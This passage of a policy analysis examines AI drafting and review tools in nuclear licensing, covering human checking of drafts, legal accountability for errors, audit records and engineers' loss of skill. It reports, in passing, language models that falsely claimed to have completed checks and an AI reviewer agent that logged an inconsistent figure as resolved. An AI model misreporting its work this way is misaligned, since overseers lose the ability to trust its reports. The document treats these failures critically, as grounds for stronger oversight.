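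The researchers concede that a secure log doesn't make its contents true: "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination". The citations are meant to deal with that, and they should catch an invented source, but not a claim taken faithfully from the wrong document. The scheme also doesn't require the two sides to use different models, so an applicant's agent and a regulator's agent could share the errors that Kim and colleagues found.

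Dave and colleagues tried the scheme on one mock review, of software that detects faults in a sodium purification system. In one exchange, the regulator's agent asked how sensitive the fault detector was. The applicant's agent replied, the regulator's agent asked a follow-up question, and the two rounds took under two minutes in total. In another, the answers showed that the formal test reports were unfinished and had not had an independent quality review. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal request and stopped for a person to approve it, as the designers intended.

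The exchange that went smoothly is more worrying. The applicant's agent reported that the detector had a 1% chance of a false alarm, used a window of 100 readings lasting about 1.7 minutes, and would raise less than one false alarm a day. A day has about 860 such windows, so if each is one test with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operators would get eight or nine a day. Further filtering may explain the difference, but the regulator's agent didn't ask why the figures differed. Its follow-up was about detection times, and the exchange was logged as resolved. Dave and colleagues say that the answers fully satisfied the inquiry.

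The exchange created no formal obligation, so no one had to sign anything. A person could have been watching, but the scheme is meant to free people from watching routine questions. An engineer with a calculator or a better model might have stopped to check the false-alarm rate.

The main result is a projection that the agents would cut the time for a full design review from 42 months to 15 and the cost from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million. The cost savings depend on what fractions of human work the agents replace. The researchers estimated these fractions themselves, informed by studies of consultants and programmers, and did not measure them in the mock review. For the difficult questions that make up most of the workload, their middle estimate is 72%.

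Dave and colleagues also rely on a finding that 95% of the 1,236 licensing documents they examined proceeded "without blocking issues". A language model classified the documents, and the phrase means only that nobody was waiting for something like NRC guidance or a vendor's data. A question can still be hard without such obstacles. In the researchers' own cost model, 57% of questions need deep engineering analysis, another 7% need new methods, and only 12% are routine.

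The 15 months depend heavily on how fast experts can check the agents' work. For questions that need new methods, the model uses a rate of three a day, so the 252 questions that can run in parallel take 84 days. For deep engineering questions, the rate is 12.5 a day. If experts cleared half as many in every category, the same formula would give nearly 20 months. That total includes six months of preparation before the application, so the review might still meet the 18-month limit. But a deadline based on three a day would press reviewers to keep up that pace even when they needed more time to think.

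### Making review count

The easiest way for licensees and regulators to make reviewers more likely to disagree with a wrong output is to have them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of slowing people down on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants who were slowed down accepted wrong advice less often than those who simply got the advice with an explanation. They also disliked these designs the most, so an organisation that chooses software by staff preference may end up with the version that does least to stop them accepting wrong advice.

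The NRC could apply this to the graded reviews. If a specialist spent five minutes assigning each of the 120 areas to a bin before seeing SimplifAI's answer, the work would take 10 hours. Staff could then discuss only the areas where the specialist and SimplifAI differed.

A licensee can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors in the drafts they check. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. Suppose a licensee plants 20 errors in a set of drafts and the reviewers find 15, along with 30 genuine ones. If planted and genuine errors are equally hard to find, the reviewers catch about 75% of both, so the drafts contained about 40 genuine errors and about 10 are still there. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 51% to 91%, so the licensee would need to combine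 results from many drafts.

The planted errors should resemble the dangerous ones. Reviewers can catch a misspelled pump number by proofreading, but they have to open the records to catch a false statement that someone inspected the shaft. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the plant uses the documents.

Reviewers who use different methods are less likely to share a blind spot. Boehm and Basili report that reviews in which each person reads from an assigned perspective, such as a user's or a tester's, catch 35% more defects than undirected reviews. For pump A, one engineer could redo the forecast from the original readings without looking at the draft, while another takes the drawings to the pump and traces where the water goes. The second engineer might find the bypass that every document leaves out, but a third person reading the draft at a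 desk would not.

The schedule has to include time for these checks. If a 200-page draft has five checkable statements on each page, and opening the source for each takes three minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours. That is still much less time than a team needs to write such a document, so the software is still worth having. But if a manager allows only one day for the review, reviewers won't have time to check most of the statements.

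Reviewers also need time to disagree. An engineer can approve the evaluation of pump A in a minute, but if she rejects it, she may have to write up her reasons, find someone to repeat a test and explain the delay to the shift manager. The licensee can reduce this difference in effort by requiring approvers to list the original records they opened, and by letting any reviewer pause a deadline while a question is unresolved.

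The licensee should also record how often reviewers reject a draft or change it substantially. If that rate falls to zero, the software may have become very good, or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. The licensee can tell which by measuring whether reviewers still catch the planted errors.

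## Accountability: who answers for advice that was wrong

Even careful reviewers will miss some errors, and responsibility for them can mean at least three things. Legal responsibility for safety is the duty to keep the plant safe, and it applies before anything goes wrong. Liability is the obligation to pay for damage afterwards. The third is a professional's duty to explain what she relied on, what she checked, and why she thought that was enough. A company can be legally responsible and pay every claim without anyone in it being able to explain why it approved a wrong figure.

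Nuclear law is unusually clear about who is responsible for safety and who pays, but less clear about who must be able to explain a judgement. Most of the accountability problems AI creates concern that duty to explain.

### The licensee's responsibility

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) places the prime responsibility for safety on whoever runs the facility that creates the risk. The licensee keeps this responsibility for the life of the plant, although designers, manufacturers and contractors have duties of their own. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), a treaty binding Britain and the United States, requires each country to ensure that the licensee bears the prime responsibility.

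A licensee may pass some of the work of governing an AI system to its suppliers but is still legally accountable, according to *ONR's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (ONR, 2024). Under American quality assurance rules, a licensee may similarly have contractors run its quality programme but remains responsible for it.

British law also makes it hard for a licensee to blame the software. In a prosecution for failing to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, the defendant has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A licensee that had approved a wrong leak limit would have to show that a further check would have been grossly disproportionate. That is difficult if the check only required opening one document.

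### Who pays

The two main treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents are the Paris Convention (1960), which Britain belongs to, and the Vienna Convention (1963). Both "channel" liability to the operator, so people harmed by an accident claim against the operator alone and don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. In return, countries may cap the operator's liability, which the operator must cover with insurance or other funds. The British cap for a power reactor is rising in yearly steps to €1.2 billion.

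If a wrong leak limit made an accident worse, the plant's neighbours could claim compensation from the operator without finding out whether the engineer or the software had caused the error. They couldn't sue the software vendor. The operator could recover what it paid from the vendor only if their contract expressly allowed it. It could also recover the money from an individual who had meant to cause the damage.

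Governments chose this arrangement partly because suppliers would not sell to nuclear plants if one faulty part could bankrupt them. However, it gives suppliers less financial reason to be careful. Making vendors liable might not help much, because a start-up worth €50 million could pay at most a tenth of a €500 million claim.

Under the American scheme, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, people harmed by an accident can sue the vendor as well as the operator, but the same pool of money pays the damages no matter who is liable. The site's insurance covers the first $500 million. The owners of all the country's power reactors share the cost beyond that, up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. So the vendor would probably pay little or nothing under this scheme either.

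Neither arrangement covers most of the operator's own losses. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, for about $4 billion. The owner argued that the supplier had known since a 1977 incident at Davis-Besse that operators might wrongly cut back the emergency cooling, and had failed to warn other plants. The companies settled in 1983 for $37 million in rebates on the supplier's services, less than 1% of the claim. A licensee that lost months of production because of a wrong AI draft might recover even less, since software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees.

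### What the licensee must tell the regulator

The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) separately requires that the information American licensees give the agency or must keep on file be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule makes no exception for honest mistakes or software-generated text. A wrong leak limit would therefore violate it even if everyone had acted in good faith, though the NRC considers intent when deciding on a penalty.

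The same regulation gives a licensee two working days to report information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public safety. The licensee can break this provision only if it has recognised the significance itself. If software files a serious condition report as routine and no engineer reads it, the licensee has nothing to report under this provision, although other reporting rules may still apply. The wording made more sense in 1987, when a person would have read every report.

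These rules may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor regulations. *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) describes the proposal as the agency's latest step to carry out a presidential order. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists ten main changes, including updated rules for reporting defects and less routine reporting and record-keeping. A change to the duty of accuracy is not among them. The public has 30 days to comment after official publication, so the proposal could not have become law by early October. The newer regulations for advanced reactors contain the same duty and extend it to companies that hold approvals for reactor designs (eCFR, *§ 53.070 Completeness and accuracy of information*).

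An earlier proposal may matter more for AI. It would streamline the quality assurance criteria, and the final rule is due in December, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). The existing criteria require someone other than the original designer to check design work. If an engineer asks a language model for an analysis and then reviews the result, a licensee could claim that the software was the author and the engineer the independent checker. The analysis would then involve one person instead of two. The NRC could prevent this by stating that whoever requests an analysis from a model counts as its author.

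Under Britain's standard licence conditions, a licensee must make adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases (condition 14) and keep records that demonstrate compliance, normally for 30 years (condition 6). Breaking a condition is a criminal offence. Because the conditions apply to the licensee's arrangements, an inspector can object to how a plant checks its AI drafts even if no one has found an error in them.

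### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody can justly answer. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing how it would behave.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so neither its maker nor its user can predict it.
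3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over what it does.
4. The machine itself can't be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible.

This claim is wrong about nuclear law. The operator pays for damage whether or not it could have predicted the cause, and the licensee is responsible for safety at its site even when a contractor makes the mistake.

The first step is more convincing as a claim about blame, since it seems unfair to blame an engineer for something she could neither foresee nor prevent. But the second step confuses predicting a particular error with predicting that errors will happen. Nobody could have predicted that the Idaho tool would generate a leak limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500. Since the Idaho trial, though, anyone who buys such a tool can predict that it will sometimes give a wrong limit. That is enough to require a check, just as a plant that can't predict which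 bolt will crack still has to inspect its bolts.

Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning during use. The systems in ONR's sandbox don't, because their developers fix the model after training. A fixed model can still produce surprising outputs, but its user knows it is the same model the developers tested.

ONR's policy also partly avoids the problem of prediction. A licensee must be able to explain what could happen if its AI fails, and ONR expects more explanation the more safety relies on the AI. If conventional equipment controls the risk anyway, the licensee need only show that an AI failure could do no harm, which it could do without being able to explain any single output. ONR expects much more for a safety-critical function.

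The law has more difficulty when everyone behaved well. Suppose the vendor disclosed the tool's known faults, the licensee tested it properly, and the engineer made every check the procedure required, but a wrong limit still got through. The licensee is responsible and the operator pays, yet nobody deserves blame. This is less strange than Matthias's argument suggests, because metal fatigue can also cause harm that is nobody's fault. The greater danger may be that people look for someone to blame anyway. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called the mismatch between the wish to punish and the lack of a suitable culprit a "retribution gap", and warned that it could lead to scapegoating.

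Only the part of Matthias's argument about explanation still holds. If a human author had written 10,500, a colleague could ask him why, and he might find that he had copied the figure from a superseded test plan. Nobody can reliably get that kind of explanation by asking a language model.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how scapegoating happens in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish compares it to the person closest to an automated system, who has limited control over the system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

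One of Elish's main cases is Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had been signalled to open, but when it went out, the operators thought the valve was shut. More than 100 alarms were sounding. Another instrument misled the operators into thinking the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

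Many early accounts blamed the operators. The presidential commission that investigated also called their actions the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, bad control-room design and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. Elish argues that blaming the operators leaves out the people who designed the light and wrote the procedures.

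The later Davis-Besse case is closer to the question of signatures. The plant's owner paid $28 million to settle with prosecutors over false statements about the plant's corroded reactor vessel. Prosecutors also charged three individuals, none of them a senior executive, and juries convicted two and acquitted the third. One of those convicted, the engineering manager David Geisen, had approved letters to the NRC that contained false statements, but argued that he hadn't known they were false. In 2009 an NRC licensing board reviewing his ban from the industry found that the agency's staff had not proved that he knew.

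Two tribunals disagreed about what one man knew when he approved a document, and an engineer who signs an AI draft could face the same dispute. Under American rules, individual misconduct must be deliberate, so an honest oversight doesn't qualify. But a court can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if she had known it, and an engineer who signed 200 pages in an hour might have trouble proving that she was busy rather than avoiding the facts.

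Elish's idea fits her less well than it fits the operators at Three Mile Island, because she has much more control than they did. She isn't facing an emergency, she can look up the source of a number, and she can refuse to sign. But a manager can take away most of that control by limiting her time. For example, the earlier 200-page draft needs 50 hours of checking. If the manager allows only eight, she can check 160 of its 1,000 statements. She would sensibly start with the safety limits, but her signature would also cover the 840 statements she had no time to check.

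The licensee could fix this by narrowing what the signature covers. The engineer would sign only for the statements she had checked, and the manager who set the deadline would sign for accepting the rest unchecked. Managers may dislike this, but it holds each person responsible for what they controlled. It also lets an inspector see that the engineer didn't have time to check everything.

An engineer under pressure to sign can also go to the regulator, ONR. It accepts concerns about a site's current or planned use of AI, and about decisions not to use it. Whistleblowers can remain anonymous. This protects her only if she recognises the problem before she signs.

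### The wrong leak limit

Suppose the Idaho draft had been for a commercial reactor. An engineer signs it, the licensee submits it, and its wrong leak limit goes into the test procedure. A year later, the containment building passes a test it should have failed, and an inspector then finds the mistake.

**The engineer** can say what she checked, whether she compared the limit with a source document, what she thought her signature covered, and how much time she had. If she checked only the arithmetic, she should be able to say who was meant to check the inputs. She can't explain why the software produced 10,500, and nobody should expect her to.

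The licensee bears the most responsibility. It chose the tool, set the deadline and decided who would review the draft. The inspector can ask what tests the licensee ran before using the tool and whether it knew that the search component couldn't read tables. The inspector will also want to know which other documents the licensee drafted with the same software, since they may contain similar errors. The licensee can say that its engineer signed the document, but that doesn't explain why it thought her review would be enough.

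The licensee can ask **the vendor** which faults it knew of, when it told its customers, and what it changed between versions, if their contract allows it. The NRC has less power here. Its accuracy rules cover licensees, applicants and holders of design approvals, but not a company that only sells drafting software. Another rule requires suppliers of safety-related equipment, and of some associated analysis, to report serious defects, but a general drafting tool probably falls outside it. The September proposal would revise that rule, so the NRC could clarify when it covers AI.

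**The regulator** can explain what it examined. If its staff checked only a sample of the document and the leak limit was outside that sample, they should be able to say how they chose it and whether software helped. Missing the error doesn't make the regulator responsible for the plant's safety. After Three Mile Island, the owner also sued the US government over the NRC's conduct, and lost.

The NRC may have to answer such questions more often. A rule it finalised in October 2026 lets commercial applicants reuse analysis and test data from the energy and defence departments' reactor projects. An error that AI introduced into a national laboratory's documents could therefore spread to a commercial application. The applicant would still have to meet every requirement, and the NRC has stated that nothing in the rule lets it "forego an independent review", as FedScoop reports. If the NRC approved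 a wrong limit that came from another department, it could not defend itself by citing that department's approval.

### What to put in the contract

The licensee can answer for the tool only if the vendor supplies the evidence. ONR warns in its sandbox report that intellectual property disputes could prevent this, but gives no example of a vendor withholding data. The weld and sludge systems are in-house developments, and the project's short timetable limited how much outside suppliers could contribute to the discussions. The warning is plausible, but ONR didn't test it on a real contract.

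ONR expects a licensee to be an intelligent customer, one that knows enough to specify, understand and judge what it buys. For AI, that includes knowing how the product fails. ONR also finds that the nuclear sector is short of the necessary skills. A licensee without them might receive all the vendor's test results and be unable to tell that the tests included no tables.

The licensee should deal with this before signing a contract, as ONR recommends, because a vendor has little reason to share its records once the plant depends on its product. A useful contract would require the vendor to report known faults promptly, give notice before changing the model, and keep the old version available while the plant tests the new one. It would also let the licensee and its regulator see relevant test results in confidence. A vendor may fairly refuse to share its training data or the model itself.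 In that case, the licensee should use the tool only where it can check the output without them.

A small licensee may be unable to get such terms from a large AI company. Several licensees could negotiate together, or buy from a specialist nuclear vendor that has agreed terms with the AI company. But the vendor can pass on only what it receives, so if the AI company changes the model without notice, the vendor may know no more about the change than the plant does.

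### Records that make an answer possible

An unsigned opinion piece, *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, predicts that an NRC reviewer will one day ask which version of a model produced a section, whether the tool's configuration has changed since, and whether anyone can independently verify the work of an AI reviewer. It claims the industry has no formal basis for answering. That is probably an overstatement, since nuclear quality assurance already requires extensive records, and a company may keep logs that it doesn't mention in an announcement. Still, a licensee should be able to answer these questions.

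The article's model is nuclear material accounting, in which plants track uranium and plutonium so closely that a missing quantity triggers an investigation. It proposes similar tracking for AI agents, with a record each time one is created, copied, merged or retired. The analogy is limited because material accounting detects losses, and nothing goes missing when software replaces 5,500 with 10,500. For a drafting tool, tracking the source of each statement would be more useful.

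| Record | What it could settle about the wrong leak limit |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions | Which other documents came from the same setup |
| Passages the search gave the model, with their editions | Whether the correct limit of 5,500 ever reached the model |
| The first draft and every later change, with names | Whether the software or a person introduced 10,500 |
| Reviewer, statements checked, sources opened and time allowed | Whether anyone compared the limit with its source |
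| The vendor's notices of faults and updates | Whether the vendor or the licensee already knew of the problem |

Nobody can ask the model for its reasons, but the retrieved passages partly make up for this. An investigator can use them to tell whether the search or the model caused the error, without knowing how the model works internally. If none of the passages contained the correct limit, the search failed, and the licensee should look for other facts the search missed. If one did, the model had the right figure and still produced a wrong one, so the licensee should recheck every number in the model's drafts.

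The licensee has to save this material when it makes the draft. It may need a British safety record for 30 years, but the cloud service withdrew GPT-4o after 22 months. An investigator who knew only the model's name could not run it again after it was withdrawn, and even if it were still available, it might produce a different draft. The text and the passages take up very little storage, so cost does not justify failing to save them.

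Records can also help a licensee shift blame to the reviewer. A log might show that an engineer opened a source for only four seconds, but not that her manager had given her 30 documents to approve that day. The record of a reviewer's work should therefore include the deadline, her workload and any objection she raised. The NRC's plan to reduce routine record-keeping may remove paperwork that nobody uses, but a licensee would need these records if it had to explain a wrong limit ten years later.

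## Skill: what the profession could lose and what it would need

Most safeguards against AI errors depend on skilled engineers. A licensee that has to explain a wrong limit ten years after setting it needs engineers who can understand its records. An engineer can reject a bad evaluation of a pump only if she knows how pumps fail, and many engineers learned that by writing evaluations themselves.

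Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the underlying problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant normally. But automation has removed the everyday work that kept the operator in practice. After years of watching screens, a formerly experienced operator may control the process like a beginner.

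Bainbridge thought that operators who lack practice get worse at diagnosis as well as manual control. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build it by trying things and seeing what works. Classroom lessons without practice are a poor substitute. An operator who follows a computer's advice also gets no practice in working out the answer.

An engineer evaluating pump A usually has time to look up what she has forgotten, but she has to suspect there is something to look up. If she no longer remembers that a blocked strainer can reduce the flow, she won't look for the strainer's inspection record.

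In 1983, the people monitoring automated plants had often run them by hand first, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack their skills. AI drafting is at the same stage. The expert who reviewed Gordian's 208 pages almost certainly learned the work without such a tool. A 22-year-old who joins the industry this year could be a senior reviewer by 2041 but may learn the work with AI, so today's successful reviews are weak evidence of how well she will do.

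### Experts who forget and beginners who never learn

When an expert's skill fades, the licensee can detect the loss by testing her today and again in three years. She can probably recover much of the skill with practice, because she once knew the work well.

A beginner who never acquires the skill will not show a decline in scores. Her drafts may look excellent because the software writes them, and experienced colleagues may catch what she misses. The licensee might not discover that she lacks the skill until those colleagues retire.

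Junior engineers often learn from corrections to their routine work. Suppose one assumes in a draft that pump A's flow will keep falling at the same rate, and a senior engineer asks how she ruled out a crack. She will probably ask herself that question next time. If software writes the draft, the senior engineer corrects the software's mistake, and the junior engineer may never hear about it.

Not all routine work teaches this much. An engineer who spends a year copying test results between tables learns little beyond where the results are. A licensee that wants to protect its junior engineers' training therefore has to decide which tasks teach them something, which is harder than banning the software or letting it do everything.

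### Doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence that AI erodes experts' performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

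The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The design can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload might explain the result. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could happen by chance if those earlier rates were unusually high.

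The results with the tool switched on add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. If nothing else had changed, a helpful tool should have raised the rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that exposure to AI made doctors worse, and they suggest that trials comparing the tool with unaided doctors may therefore exaggerate its benefit.

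Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The tool was on or off depending on the date, and the doctors still did 47% of the later examinations without it. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the prompts and paid less attention without them, as the researchers suppose. If so, regular days off from the software might not protect skills, because these doctors already had them.

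Later and larger studies have mostly not found the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and in 27.2% after it was taken away, a difference that chance could easily explain.

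The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had the tool and 39.5% while they had it. After it was removed, they found polyps in 36.3%, but these patients were somewhat different, and after adjusting for this the doctors did no better than at the start. So they did better with the AI but learned little from it. The trial can't rule out a lasting fall of up to about five percentage points in either group, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

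*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection without AI did not decline over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence of lost skill.

There is even less research on beginners, and some of it favours AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. With 6,000 patients, the study measured these six doctors' detection rates precisely, but one naturally observant trainee could account for much of the gap.

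If the benefit is real, it may come from how the trainees trained. They steered the camera and inspected the bowel themselves while the AI pointed out things they might have missed. A junior engineer who receives a finished evaluation of pump A has not done the equivalent work. Her training would be closer to theirs if she wrote the evaluation herself and the software then pointed out possible gaps.

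Studies of airline pilots distinguish manual flying skills from mental ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

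Practice matters for manual control too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. The pilots' accuracy depended mainly on recent practice and training, and much less on how long ago they had left flight school. Neither team tested the same pilots before and after years of flying with automation, so their results are indirect evidence of decline.

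These are all analogies, and the pilots' difficulty with mental tasks is probably the most relevant to engineers, whose work is largely mental. Engineers may also be at greater risk than the doctors, because a doctor soon learns from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, while an engineer may wait years to learn that an evaluation was wrong, or never find out.

### Is it like a calculator?

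Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call it "skill reallocation" in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this with calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need if the tool is absent or wrong.

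Engineers gave up long division without making reactors less safe because calculators are so consistently right that nobody needs long division to check them. The language models in the Farley tests produced false claims about completed checks, and a person who understood the work had to notice. As long as engineers' knowledge is the main check on the software, losing that knowledge removes the check.

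The comparison becomes more persuasive as a tool gets more reliable at a particular task. Once a plant had good evidence that its search tool doesn't miss old test reports, it could let its engineers forget how to find them by hand. It has much less reason to let them forget how to judge whether a trend in the test results will continue.

### What is known about nuclear engineers

No published study appears to have measured whether nuclear engineers or inspectors lose skill by using AI. The closest finding comes from ONR's 2026 sandbox workshops, where regulators and industry agreed that a safety case for an AI application must adequately consider how greater reliance on AI could affect staff's skills, situational awareness and safety culture in the near and long term. This is expert opinion on what licensees should address, and ONR has not made it a formal regulatory position.

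ONR considers the issue especially important when people are supposed to make the final decision, or when losing the AI system could affect safety. Both could apply to pump A. Suppose the operator has declared the pump inoperable, the plant has 72 hours to return it to service, and the drafting tool fails that morning. Engineers who once needed one day to write the analysis for a repair may now need four days. The plant would then have to shut down, or its managers would be tempted to accept a less thorough analysis.

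A licensee could find out whether skills are fading by testing its engineers before it introduces the software. Each engineer would diagnose a set of old faults without AI, and the licensee would repeat the test with different faults every year or two. If the share of faults diagnosed correctly fell from 80% to 70%, the licensee would need about 290 independent cases in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is about 15 cases for each of 20 engineers, so smaller plants would have to pool their results. The first test is urgent because the baseline can't be measured once everyone uses the software.

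### Storing what retiring engineers know

Supporters of AI argue the opposite, that it will preserve expertise the industry is about to lose anyway. Fingleton's recruitment figures for Britain imply that about 16,000 of today's nuclear workers will leave within five years. If the industry finds the 40,000 recruits it needs, and all of them are new to the industry and stay, a third of its workforce will have less than five years' experience. The NRC is losing experienced staff too.

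FedScoop reports that Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, hopes newer employees will be able to draw on "decades of institutional knowledge". ONR is trying something similar. Its innovation lead, Paolo Picca, told Maddie Hall in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* about a trial that uses language models to capture inspectors' expertise before they retire or move on. He thinks the trial could also help ONR develop its apprenticeship and graduate schemes, but he gave no results.

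The claim is plausible for knowledge that people have written down or can explain. An engineer about to retire might tell an interviewer that fitters replaced pump A's impeller with a slightly smaller one in 2011, which is why its flow doesn't match the manual. A new engineer could find this out in 2035 by asking why the figures disagree. Without the interview, she might waste a week looking for the cause or wrongly conclude that the pump was worn. Tacit knowledge, such as the ability to hear that a pump sounds wrong, is much harder to store this way.

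A model can also garble what the expert said, and after she has left, nobody may know enough to correct it. The licensee should therefore start this work well before her last month. In her final year, she could answer 50 questions about the cooling system, grade the model's answers to the same questions, and correct the record where it was wrong or incomplete. A junior engineer could sit in on the grading and ask why an answer that looked reasonable was wrong. The junior engineer might learn more from that than from the finished archive.

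Storing knowledge doesn't solve the training problem. An engineer may learn from the archive why the impeller is smaller, but she still has to decide whether that explains today's reading. The same software might help her find the explanation and then draft the evaluation for her, which would deprive her of practice in using what she found. A licensee could avoid this by giving junior engineers the search tool years before the drafting tool.

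### What engineers would need to be able to do

Engineers who work with AI need some new skills and most of the old ones. The table lists example exercises that a licensee might use to test each skill.

| Skill | What it consists of | An exercise on pump A |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | Asking the right question, choosing the documents, and stating what the answer must include | Rewrite "justify keeping pump A in service" so that the software also looks for reasons to stop it |
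| Tracing claims to sources | Opening the original, checking its edition, and deciding whether it supports the claim | Find out whether anyone made the shaft inspection that the draft mentions |
| Knowing how models fail | Predicting which statements are likely to be wrong and which errors will look convincing | Pick the five statements to check first, and explain the choice |
| Designing tests | Choosing realistic cases, deciding beforehand what counts as failure, and looking for misses as well as false alarms | Assemble old pump evaluations, including some with missing records |
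| Acting as an intelligent customer | Knowing what evidence to request, judging it, and being able to refuse the product | Find the kind of document that a vendor's test report left out |
| Deep domain knowledge | Knowing how the equipment works, how it fails, and how the real plant differs from the drawings | Diagnose the falling flow from the readings and a visit, without a draft |

Few people will have all six skills, and a licensee doesn't need everyone to have them. A small group could test and buy the tools. But every engineer who approves AI drafts needs domain knowledge, some idea of how the tool fails, and the habit of opening sources.

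ONR stresses that licensees and regulators must both combine AI knowledge with a thorough understanding of the application. A separate AI team would not achieve this if its members rarely spoke to the engineers. An AI specialist might know that a tool's search component can't read tables without realising that the containment's leak limit is in one, while a containment engineer would know where the limit is but might assume that the software could read it. If they planned the work together, either could prevent the tool from missing the limit.

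ONR also wants operators to understand an AI system's intended scope, limitations and ways of failing, so that they recognise when it is behaving oddly. Unlike an engineer's knowledge of how bearings wear, which lasts her whole career, her training on how models fail needs updating whenever the plant changes its model. Someone who learned about AI errors from GPT-4o's drafts might look for invented numbers, which newer models probably produce less often, and overlook a correct number with the wrong meaning.

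The intelligent customer role is the one where ONR identifies a present shortage. A small licensee can hire an outside specialist to examine a vendor's tests, but it still needs someone who can tell whether the specialist asked about the plant's own uses of the system. Without that person, the licensee can't judge the specialist's work any more than it could judge the vendor's.

### Keeping the skills alive

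Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift. An engineering department could do the equivalent by writing one in ten evaluations without the AI software. Suppose 20 engineers write 500 evaluations a year and the software saves five hours on each. Writing 50 of them without it would give up 250 of the 2,500 hours saved, and each engineer would write two or three a year this way.

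No one knows whether two or three is enough. The department should pick the evaluations at random, since busy engineers would be tempted to choose the easy ones. It could then run the software on the same cases and compare the results, which would catch some errors by both the engineers and the software. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals do something similar, by scheduling work without AI and keeping separate records of how well staff do with and without it.

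The colonoscopy results for this remedy are mixed. AI was available for only part of the work in both Poland and Japan, but detection without it fell only in Poland. Practice should help if people are forgetting how to do the work, but it may not if they have only become less attentive. In that case, the licensee would do better to make them commit to a judgement before they see the software's.

The nuclear industry already runs exercises for reactor operators. Under the regulations in force in 2025, American operators had to pass an operating test every year and a written exam every two years. Plants train their engineers too, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not require engineers to pass a comparable yearly test of diagnosis.

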